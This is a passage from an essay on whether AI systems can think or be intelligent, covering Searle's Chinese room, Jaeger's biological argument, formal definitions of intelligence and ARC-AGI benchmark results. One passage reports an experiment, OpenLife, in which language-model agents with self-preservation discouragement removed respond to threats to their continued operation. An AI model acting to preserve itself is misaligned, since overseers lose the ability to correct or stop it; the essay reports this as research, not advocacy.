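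Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether thinking is more like digesting or adding. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper. The operator didn't need to know how to play chess, but the moves were real chess moves, and a good enough program would win real games. If thinking is more like adding, a good enough simulation of thinking is thinking.

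The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same difficulty with a man called Otto, whose neurons fail one by one. Surgeons replace them with artificial neurons, which Searle operates by radio from his room, following a program. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. If Searle is right about the pipes, Otto must at some point stop meaning anything by his words, even though his friends couldn't tell and he would presumably still insist that he was fine.

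### The magnet in the dark room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with an argument of the same form in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). Its premises are that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither luminance nor enough to produce it. Its conclusion is that electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light. Someone in the 1860s could have defended this against James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, by describing a man who pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

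Maxwell was right. The man does produce waves, but their frequency is about 10^15 times too low for them to be visible. If he pumps once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. Someone who didn't know this might well say that frequency was irrelevant and that the room already contained everything the theory required.

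GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce a token. If the man in the Chinese room did this arithmetic by hand, at one operation a second and without sleeping, he would take about 11,000 years per token. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about a process that large, and the picture of a man with a rule book encourages people to imagine a much smaller one.

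Searle extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a gym full of men who know no Chinese, each doing the work of a few artificial neurons. Churchland and Churchland calculate that simulating a brain with one person for each neuron and a child for each connection would take at least 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They think that if such a system faithfully copied a brain, it should be presumed able to think until someone shows otherwise.

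Searle rejects the comparison with light because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while symbols as such have no power except to cause the next step of the program. The man in the room might get bored and treat the characters as chess moves, while an onlooker treats them as stock-market predictions. Searle thinks the symbols would fit any of these readings and therefore have no meaning of their own.

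But a running program is a physical process. In a parody reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers argues that recipes are formal, that form is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. The symbols can't be reinterpreted as freely as the chess example suggests, either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a questioner can ask a Chinese speaker for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. There are infinitely many such questions, so the rule book has to contain a method for adding. To read the same exchanges as chess, the onlooker would need a dictionary that turned every correct sum into a legal move. There is no reason to expect such a dictionary to exist unless it did most of the computing itself. The way the room uses the symbols therefore limits what they could mean,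 though this doesn't prove that the room understands numbers.

The luminous room shows that failing to find an effect in a slow, small case is poor evidence that it is absent from a fast, large one. This removes much of the intuitive support for R3 and P3, but it doesn't show that computation ever produces understanding. Maxwell had calculated from electrical measurements that electromagnetic waves would travel at about the speed of light, which was strong evidence that light was electromagnetic. Nobody has a comparable result for computation and understanding, and Churchland and Churchland didn't claim one. They agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubted that programs built from explicit rules would ever think, because such programs had done badly at tasks like recognising objects. They had more hope for machines organised like brains.

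The analogy also gives less support than it may seem to the idea that more computation alone produces understanding. A million men pumping magnets once a second would leave the room as dark as one man does, because only pumping faster could produce visible light. If more computation can produce understanding, it probably matters what the extra computation does.

### Understanding and performance

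Searle's Chinese room is supposed to perform perfectly, so his complaint isn't that computers fall short of human abilities. He says a computer hasn't stopped at the 40-yard line on its way to the goal, because it "is not playing that game." His argument doesn't rule out a program that understands nothing but can converse, prove theorems or manage a company as well as anyone.

This makes the room awkward support for the for-loop objection. If intelligence requires understanding in Searle's sense, the room supports P2 but counts against P4, because it matches a Chinese speaker's conversation without any intelligence.

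It is also unclear how much intelligence the room lacks. In 2010 Searle restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who thinks a system can understand without feeling anything could agree that the room has no experiences and still hold that it understands Chinese.

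*Agentic Large Language Models* describes researchers as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which a machine can meet one account of understanding and fail another. Some accounts require a satisfactory internal model of the world. Researchers can look for such a model in a network, as they looked for the features behind its rhymes, but they can't look for a kind of understanding that is supposed to be missing no matter what they find.

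### Jaeger's case for living things

Searle said that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, but he didn't say which powers those are. Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, is more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms and algorithms differ in three ways, and that general intelligence depends on what organisms have.

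One difference between organisms and programs is that organisms make themselves, which biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts only because the cell keeps its interior in a suitable state, by controlling what crosses its membrane, which is made of those parts. Each process depends on the others, and the cell must keep doing work or die, whereas a program can sit in storage indefinitely without using any energy. Jaeger concludes that an organism has a goal of its own, to go on existing, while an algorithm has only the goals that someone gives it.

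Another difference is embodiment. Computer designers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but in a cell the two are inseparable. DNA carries the code for the enzymes that read DNA, and those enzymes work only once they have folded correctly, which depends on the state of the whole cell. Jaeger doesn't think a robot body would give a computer this kind of embodiment, because engineers supply the robot's sensors and motors, whereas an organism grows its own.

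The remaining difference concerns what Jaeger, borrowing terms from Leonard Savage, calls small and large worlds. An algorithm's small world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. Every problem there has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are so ill-defined that organisms have to work out what the problem is before solving it. To narrow the search, they need to know what is relevant, but finding that out is another search that needs narrowing, and so on. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can escape this regress.

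He lists seven abilities that general intelligence requires. Three of them, reasoning, problem solving and learning, can be made formal, at least in part. He thinks that the other four can't be: using common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. His argument can be put like this:

J1. General intelligence requires having goals of one's own and coping with ill-defined problems.

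J2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself has goals of its own.

J3. Algorithms do not make and maintain themselves.

J4. Algorithms exist in a small world, where no problem is ill-defined.

Therefore, no algorithm has general intelligence.

Jaeger himself is slightly more cautious. He calls general intelligence "extremely unlikely" within the current approach to AI, and expects that if anyone creates it, it will be in a biological laboratory. But he insists that more parameters and data won't help, because agency depends on how a system is organised. This is a better version of P3 than the claim that repetition adds only quantity, because he specifies what scaling supposedly leaves out.

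### Must intelligence maintain itself?

J3 is true of today's language models, which don't manufacture the chips they run on, but it's doubtful that they therefore lack intelligence. Jaeger's argument works only if self-maintenance is necessary for intelligence. It clearly isn't sufficient, because bacteria maintain themselves, and Jaeger says that their kind of agency requires no cognition.

He could argue that only a living thing has something at stake, so only a living thing has goals of its own. But people also use their intelligence on goals that others give them. A bored accountant can still spot an error in a tax return. To do so, the accountant has to choose useful smaller goals, such as checking a suspicious figure against a receipt. An agent like Codex does this too when it chooses to look through a folder before changing a program. *Understanding Large Language Models* endorses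 the point that simple objectives can give rise to complicated ones, as when animals protect territory or form social bonds. A system's later goals may therefore be complicated even if someone else chose its original objective.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related complaint that language models have no standards of success of their own and can't evaluate their output without outside signals. The paper belongs to the enactive tradition, which ties thought to a living body's activity. Nothing bad happens to a model when its code fails. But programmers also find out whether code works by running it, and needing outside evidence to discover a mistake doesn't make a person unintelligent.

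López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, begin from biology, as Jaeger does, but separate four properties that people often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. Agency adds anticipation, so the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. A system is open-ended if it can change the range of things it could do or aim at. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that treating agency as a basic property of life explains nothing, while ascribing it to anything that returns to a preferred state would count thermostats and flames as agents. They regard internally grounded purpose as one test among several, which can't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. Their work supports Jaeger's view that organisation matters, but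 not a simple division between living things and algorithms.

Some researchers want to build the missing organisation into machines. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) agrees with Searle that adding cameras and limbs isn't enough, and proposes machines that act to keep their internal variables within limits. If that kind of regulation would be enough for meaning, being alive is only one way to meet the requirement.

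In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. They call coding agents such as Codex "sophisticated automation, not autonomy", because people set their tasks and judge the results. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks with no assigned task, giving each one memory, internet access and a monthly budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out would count as dead. One agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its description of itself as a message to "the next self who wakes up". When mass posting failed to attract readers or income, the agents wrote fewer generic posts and put more effort into relationships. The group eventually earned its first outside income.

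This is weak evidence of self-maintenance in Jaeger's sense. The researchers set the budget, created the accounts, repaired failures and removed instructions that discouraged self-preservation. The agents could find out what the experiment was about, and the models had learned from human writing, which has many characters trying to survive. Masumori and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and don't claim to have created life. But the agents picked their own projects and responded to a threat to their continued operation. This behavior came from adding more loops around a language model.

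*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) would dismiss even a much better version, because it holds that no purely computational process can reproduce the self-producing organisation of living things. Its reason is that a process counts as computation only when an observer interprets it that way. This resembles Searle's point about reading the characters as chess. The argument is hard to apply to a running agent, which stops when its budget runs out whether or not anyone is interpreting it.

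Many functionalists would reject J2. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that cognition is a matter of how the states of a brain's output surface depend on earlier states of its input surface. Any system with the same dependencies as a person's brain has the same beliefs and other cognitive properties, whatever it is made of and however it works in between. Pelczar applies this even to a version of Block's machine that runs a human body from a huge set of spreadsheets. Few people will want to go that far. More common forms of functionalism also require the right internal organisation, which rules out the spreadsheets but not silicon. Pelczar places Block at the opposite end of the range, among those who think that a mind needs biological processes. On the more common functionalist view, Jaeger would have to show that self-manufacture contributes something to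 thinking that no other mechanism could. His examples mostly show how it helps living things stay alive.

### Do agents live in a small world?

J4 can refer to a model's inputs or to the problems those inputs describe. A language model receives tokens from a fixed list, so its world is small and well-defined in the first sense. But the problem the tokens describe may be ill-defined. If someone asks an agent to make a website "feel less cluttered", the request is a definite string of characters, but nobody has specified what would count as success. The agent has to decide which pages matter, what to remove and when to stop.

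The same description fits a person's inputs. Churchland and Churchland say that the retina sends the brain almost a million separate signals at once. The set of nerve fibres is fixed at any moment, but that doesn't mean seeing presents only well-defined problems. Jaeger would answer that the body grew those fibres, while engineers supplied the computer's connections. But where the channels came from doesn't affect whether the messages they carry are ambiguous.

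The regress about relevance doesn't separate organisms from algorithms either. Jaeger says even a bacterium can overcome it, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. So the bacterium doesn't have to reason about what is relevant, because its mechanisms respond to some things and ignore the rest. Training can give a network a similar mechanism, since its attention heads learn how much weight to give each earlier token. Both kinds of mechanism can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but neither has to solve an infinite series of problems before it acts.

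Jaeger also wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 2024 ChatGPT could readily explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". This makes it hard for Jaeger to claim that such systems can't handle ambiguous language, though he can still say that ChatGPT understands neither the hamburger nor the word.

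A better objection would be that agents handle vague requests well only when those requests resemble ones in the training data, and would fail in a truly new situation. That may be true of some systems, but one would have to test it, because it doesn't follow from their being algorithms.

### Arguments that no machine could refute

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* holds that language models have fatally undermined Searle's Chinese room argument. Their performance alone can't have done so, because Searle assumed from the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Better models only bring his hypothetical case closer to reality. Discoveries about how the models represent the world could weaken his argument for people who think understanding consists in such representations, but Searle would call those representations more symbols.

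A machine's achievements also can't refute the argument in *From Maps to Metabolism* or Jaeger's claim that nothing matters to an algorithm because it isn't alive. A machine could run a laboratory for ten years, discover new drugs and train its successors without giving any of these critics a reason to change their minds.

If Searle is right, he has said something important about minds, but his argument is compatible with every possible performance, so it can't be used to predict which jobs a computer will be unable to do next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if machines came to use language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding would become "undetectable, causally inert, and irrelevant", and natural selection couldn't have favoured it. This goes slightly too far, because in people the same biology might produce both understanding and intelligent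 behaviour, and selection could have favoured that biology for the behaviour. But anyone who says this while accepting the Chinese room must also accept that some other mechanism could produce the behaviour without the understanding.

Jaeger goes further and makes a claim about capability that a machine could prove wrong. He accepts that algorithms can beat people at chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs, but says that they "cannot compete with us" at tasks that require common sense, a change of perspective or making sense of an ill-defined problem. If a machine did compete with people at these tasks, Jaeger could still say that it was only mimicking those abilities, but he would no longer have a reason to expect the mimicry to fail.

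## Definitions and tests of intelligence

A test could refute Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot compete with people at ill-defined problems, but researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. Some would measure only how well a system performs. Others would also count the practice, time or computing power it needed, and so would rate a larger system below a smaller one with the same results. People who call AI a larger for loop rarely say which standard they mean.

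### Performance alone

Turing proposed his test in 1950 because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of typed conversation. Typing hides the machine's body and voice, which have nothing to do with thought, and the judge may ask about anything.

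In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests of this kind. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. The model was the same in both conditions, so the test partly measures how well a system plays a role. A machine also has to hide whatever it does better than people, such as fast arithmetic. Turing knew that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from people, but he was interested in the machines that would pass. Block's machine, which recites stored replies, could pass without thinking.

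*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests AI with a set of examinations instead of a conversation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The examinations cover ten equally weighted abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how people's test scores group together. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

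A profile like this is useful because it shows where a system falls short, which a single conversation may not. The total score is harder to interpret. In people these abilities tend to go together, but a machine can be strong in one and weak in another, so a system that scores 90% might know almost everything and be unable to remember what it did yesterday. A bright six-year-old would also score badly, since the standard is what an educated adult has already learned.

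Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, wanted a measure for any system at all, including one with senses and goals quite unlike ours. They went through psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether or not it contains a language model. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Its score is:

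```
Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E,
       of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

Υ is the agent's intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a fixed reference computer, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

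Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a more complicated one with K = 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. One agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the other, while a second agent expects 0.5 and 1:

```
agent 1:   0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106
agent 2:   0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094
```

Simple environments count for more, so the first agent is more intelligent by this measure even though its average reward is lower. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, so nobody has to choose which tasks to include, and an agent can't do well by mastering a single game.

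However, no program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. The score also depends on the reference computer. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every computable agent gets a nearly perfect score under some choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter also leave open how the agent picks its actions, so the score doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI, which considers every program that might be producing what it observes, and which no physical computer could run.

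### Intelligence as efficiency

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in real time, and has to accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. On this view, a system needs intelligence only because it lacks the knowledge and time to calculate the best thing to do. The definition excludes a program that applies a fixed method to a problem its designers fully understood, however hard the problem.

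The definition gives no score and depends on adaptation alone, regardless of ability. It would include a system that adapts sensibly but achieves little, and exclude a brilliant one that had stopped learning. People with severe amnesia are a difficult case because they form few lasting memories but can still follow an argument and solve a puzzle in front of them. It would be strange to call them unintelligent.

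François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) keeps the emphasis on learning but tries to measure it. Chollet's complaint about tests of skill is that developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by playing 44 million games against itself. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it has built in), its experience, and how difficult the tasks make it to generalise. His full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training. For a single task and a single course of training, it comes to roughly this:

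```
intelligence = skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

Suppose that two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 at a new game. The difficulty is 1 for both, and each started with 100 units of relevant built-in knowledge. One needed 100 units of experience and the other needed 9,900:

```
system A:   0.8 × 1 / (100 +   100) = 0.004
system B:   0.8 × 1 / (100 + 9,900) = 0.00008
```

Systems A and B would score the same on a skill test, but by Chollet's measure system A is 50 times as intelligent as system B. A third system that started with 9,900 units of knowledge from its programmer and needed only 100 units of experience would score the same as system B. The formula therefore gives no credit for knowledge that the designers supplied, the kind that worried Lovelace's supporters.

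The main difficulty is measuring the quantities in the denominator. Chollet defines them in terms of the shortest programs for solving a task, so, like the Kolmogorov complexity K that Legg and Hutter use, they cannot be calculated in general.

### Saving time on new tasks

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, measure intelligence by time. They consider only tasks with a way to check an answer, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker or writing code that must pass a set of tests. Anyone with such a checker can succeed without learning anything, by trying every possible answer until one passes. Learning is valuable because it shortens the search.

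In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a search method that can solve any task of this kind. If the best specialised program for a task has a description ℓ bits long and takes time T, Levin's method takes at most about 2^ℓ × T. For a program of 40 bits that runs in one second, this is about 35,000 years. If earlier experience supplied 30 of the 40 bits, the search would take about 17 minutes. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this:

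```
log2(speed-up) = I(h : D)
```

Here h is the solution to the new task, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which the data shortens the description of the solution. On this account, how much a system has learned is the same as how much faster it has become. Ten useful bits make the search about a thousand times faster, whether they come from training or from a hint in the prompt.

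A system with enough time therefore does not need to learn. In the example, a solver with a one-second deadline would need all 40 bits, while one with 35,000 years would need none. Achille and Soatto call the second case the "savant" regime, in which a system gets everything right by brute force. They recommend measuring intelligent behaviour by success per unit of time or computation, and penalising models in training for taking too long.

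In *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time*, an article on this work, Soatto writes that as AI models grow, "they become less insightful, not more." This would help the case for P3, the premise that repetition adds only quantity, but it is stronger than anything in the paper. The theorem gives the minimum a model must learn to meet its deadline, and a model can learn more. The paper calls the savant regime a "possible failure mode" in the limit of unlimited size and computing power, and illustrates it with a sketched curve rather than measurements of real models. Current models are nowhere near that limit, since even a 200-bit answer has about 10^60 alternatives, far too many to try. Achille and Soatto also note that developers already train many reasoning models to use less time.

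Soatto also lists "traits of non-intelligence", behaviours that he thinks rule out intelligence under any definition. One is taking as long over the same task the hundredth time as the first, with no better result. Another is spending as much effort on a trivial task as on a hard one. A language model that starts afresh in every conversation has the first trait, but an agent that saves a working script and reuses it does not. Both traits are sensible complaints about a tool, but the first would again classify the person with amnesia as unintelligent.

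Speed also has no natural unit, as Soatto acknowledges with the example of a zebra at a pond. If the zebra drinks for too long, a predator may catch it, and if it runs too soon, it goes thirsty. The value of a second depends on where the zebra is. The checker is a more serious limitation, because Achille and Soatto leave out tasks in which the system must also find out what counts as success. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can handle those tasks.

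### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge of things like objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. This kind of test could help assess Larson's claim that broader imitation is not deeper generality.

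The early results favored critics of AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years, language models improved greatly at nearly everything else, but they did badly on these puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

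ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The highest score ARC Prize published in mid-2025 was 8.6%, by Claude Opus 4 at $1.93 per puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), by early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at $0.23. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July. Entries in the annual competition have to run offline on limited hardware. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported a winning score of 91.25%, up from 24% the year before.

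The Foundation describes these puzzles as 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person doesn't solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from the published data that nine or ten people tried each puzzle in one of the hidden sets and that about 4.8 of them solved it. The average person therefore solved about half of the puzzles they tried.

There is also evidence that some models had practised on similar puzzles. The Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours these puzzles use, although the prompt contained only numbers and never named the test. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check. The hidden puzzles would then differ from the practice puzzles only in their details. In Chollet's terms, the model would have gained skill through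 more experience, so its score wouldn't show that it learns efficiently.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, to be harder to practise for. It consists of short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by pressing buttons and watching what happens, and then win the game. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The Foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones.

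The score depends on how many moves a player needs the first time it sees a game. If people typically finish a level in h moves and the machine takes a, the machine gets (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating people. A machine that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Trying everything therefore scores poorly, while reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

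To set the human standard, the Foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

When the test came out, no leading model scored above 1%, and the Foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". The scores on hidden games then rose quickly:

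| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

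The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), and the December figures come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results and reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It also reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position.

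The two columns differ in the harness, the program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. After each move, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects and discards the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that OpenAI's models did so badly because their reasoning was discarded. The other harness preserves the reasoning and compresses it when it gets long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with this second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Access to its earlier work evidently helped it more than longer reasoning about each move.

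Some harnesses contribute intelligence of their own. The Foundation describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers at Duke University had developed it while looking at a few of the public games, so, like Grace's chocolate mould, it has some of the answer built in. This is less clearly true of a harness that only keeps the model from losing track of its earlier reasoning, since a person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would probably play badly too.

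The models' parameters also don't have to change during a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents agents that test guesses about a game with short sequences of moves and save the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and some reusable scripts in files. The agents ran offline on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, with no training on the test games. Each agent reads its files and plays better because of them, which is what Chollet's definition requires of a system that acquires a skill, even if a critic could say that the learning is only in the files.

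According to The Decoder, Chollet said in March that either AGI is possible and will one day solve ARC-AGI-3, since ordinary people can, or AI is merely an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. Larson holds something close to the second view. The results count against it, because nobody explained the hidden games to these models. They don't establish the first view, since a system might cope with any small puzzle game and still need help with most other things. R&D World reports that ARC Prize itself said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended tasks. The benchmark's next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can invent new ideas.

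### Which resource should count?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This idea is appealing because wasted effort is often a sign that someone hasn't understood a problem. To open a lock with a four-digit code, a person without any insight might try up to 10,000 combinations, while a person who notices that four of the keys are worn needs to try at most 24.

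But people and machines use several resources, and the ranking depends on which one we count. Astra is more efficient than a typical person in moves but much less efficient in money. The standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 hidden games, and the better run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid its human players roughly $20 for each game they solved. Computation and moves can also be traded against each other. In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, but at maximum effort it needed so many fewer moves that the run cost less and scored higher.

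Money is a poor measure of efficiency because it depends on the market. If the price of chips fell by half, the same model would count as twice as efficient without having changed. Efficiency is also not enough without skill. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. That is over 100,000 times as many points per dollar as GPT-5.2 Pro got on the hidden puzzles, but nobody would call the program 100,000 times as intelligent.

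Chollet treats experience as the most important resource, but ARC-AGI-3 measures it least, since it counts only what happens during the game. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Llama 3's training text contains 15 trillion tokens. By that comparison, language models are extremely inefficient learners. However, a child also learns from seeing. The retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so by the age of four a child has received nearly 10^15 bits through each eye, about twice the size of Llama 3's training text. Most of those bits are redundant, and they contain very little of the specialized knowledge found in text, such as tax law. There is no obvious way to convert one kind of experience into the other, so it isn't clear how much less efficient the model is.

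Some neural networks learn from very little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer trained from random parameters on only about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The models that solve nearly all of them have had far more training. By Chollet's formula, the small network is quite possibly more intelligent at these puzzles than a model that easily outscores it. Either skill can be a misleading sign of intelligence, or the formula may measure something other than what most people mean by the word. The second seems more likely, because people usually call someone intelligent for what they can work out now, and consider how long they studied only when comparing students.

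### Six cases

The table applies each criterion to the same six cases. Most of the entries are judgements rather than test results. "Exhaustive search" means a program with unlimited time that tries every possible answer until a checker accepts one.

| | Turing | Legg and Hutter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Wang | Chollet | Achille and Soatto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails | Almost zero | 0% | No, it never adapts | None, it learns no skill | None, it solves nothing new |
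| Block's lookup table | Passes for an hour | Good only at conversations it stores | Good at some text tests, zero for lasting memory | No, it never adapts | None, its skill is all built in | None outside its stored replies |
| Exhaustive search | Fails, as no checker exists for a sensible reply | Very high, if it also searches through possible environments | Good at checkable problems, zero for speed | No, it relies on unlimited resources | Very low, practice teaches it nothing | None, it succeeds without learning |
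| AlphaZero, trained on chess | Fails | Very low, it has one environment | About 0% | Not after training | Low, it needed 44 million games | High within chess |
| Language-model agent | Passes five-minute tests | High, but nobody can calculate it | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Partly, through its notes | High if only moves count, unclear if training does | High where training helps with the new task |
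| Six-year-old child | Passes, if able to type | Moderate | Low, the standard is an adult | Yes | High | High, practice makes the child faster |

Only the thermostat gets much the same verdict under every criterion. The lookup table and exhaustive search do well in some of the first three columns because the criteria of Turing, Legg and Hutter, and Hendrycks and colleagues all ignore how a system reaches its results. These criteria are behaviourist in practice, whatever their proponents believe about minds. The other three criteria exclude both systems. Chollet's formula is one way to define precisely the "richness" that Block found missing from his machine, and it doesn't require inspecting the machine while it talks.

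Chollet counts the use of more training data against a system, while Achille and Soatto count more time spent on each answer. Neither definition penalizes a larger number of parameters. Achille and Soatto recommend storing as much as possible, since a forgotten fact might have shortened a later search. For Legg and Hutter, scale can only help a system that uses it well. Wang requires a system's resources to be limited but doesn't specify how limited, so a data centre qualifies as long as its tasks could exceed its capacity.

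Only Wang's definition holds that a system that stops learning is no longer intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues deduct a tenth of the score for it. Turing's judge would notice only if the machine forgot something during the conversation. The other criteria require the system to adapt to its current situation, which an agent can do by reading its own notes. This is why the language-model agent's row is the least settled in the table. Wang's verdict depends heavily on whether keeping notes counts as learning or only as a substitute for it, but the distinction matters much less to someone who wants a job done.

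### Is the dispute only about a word?

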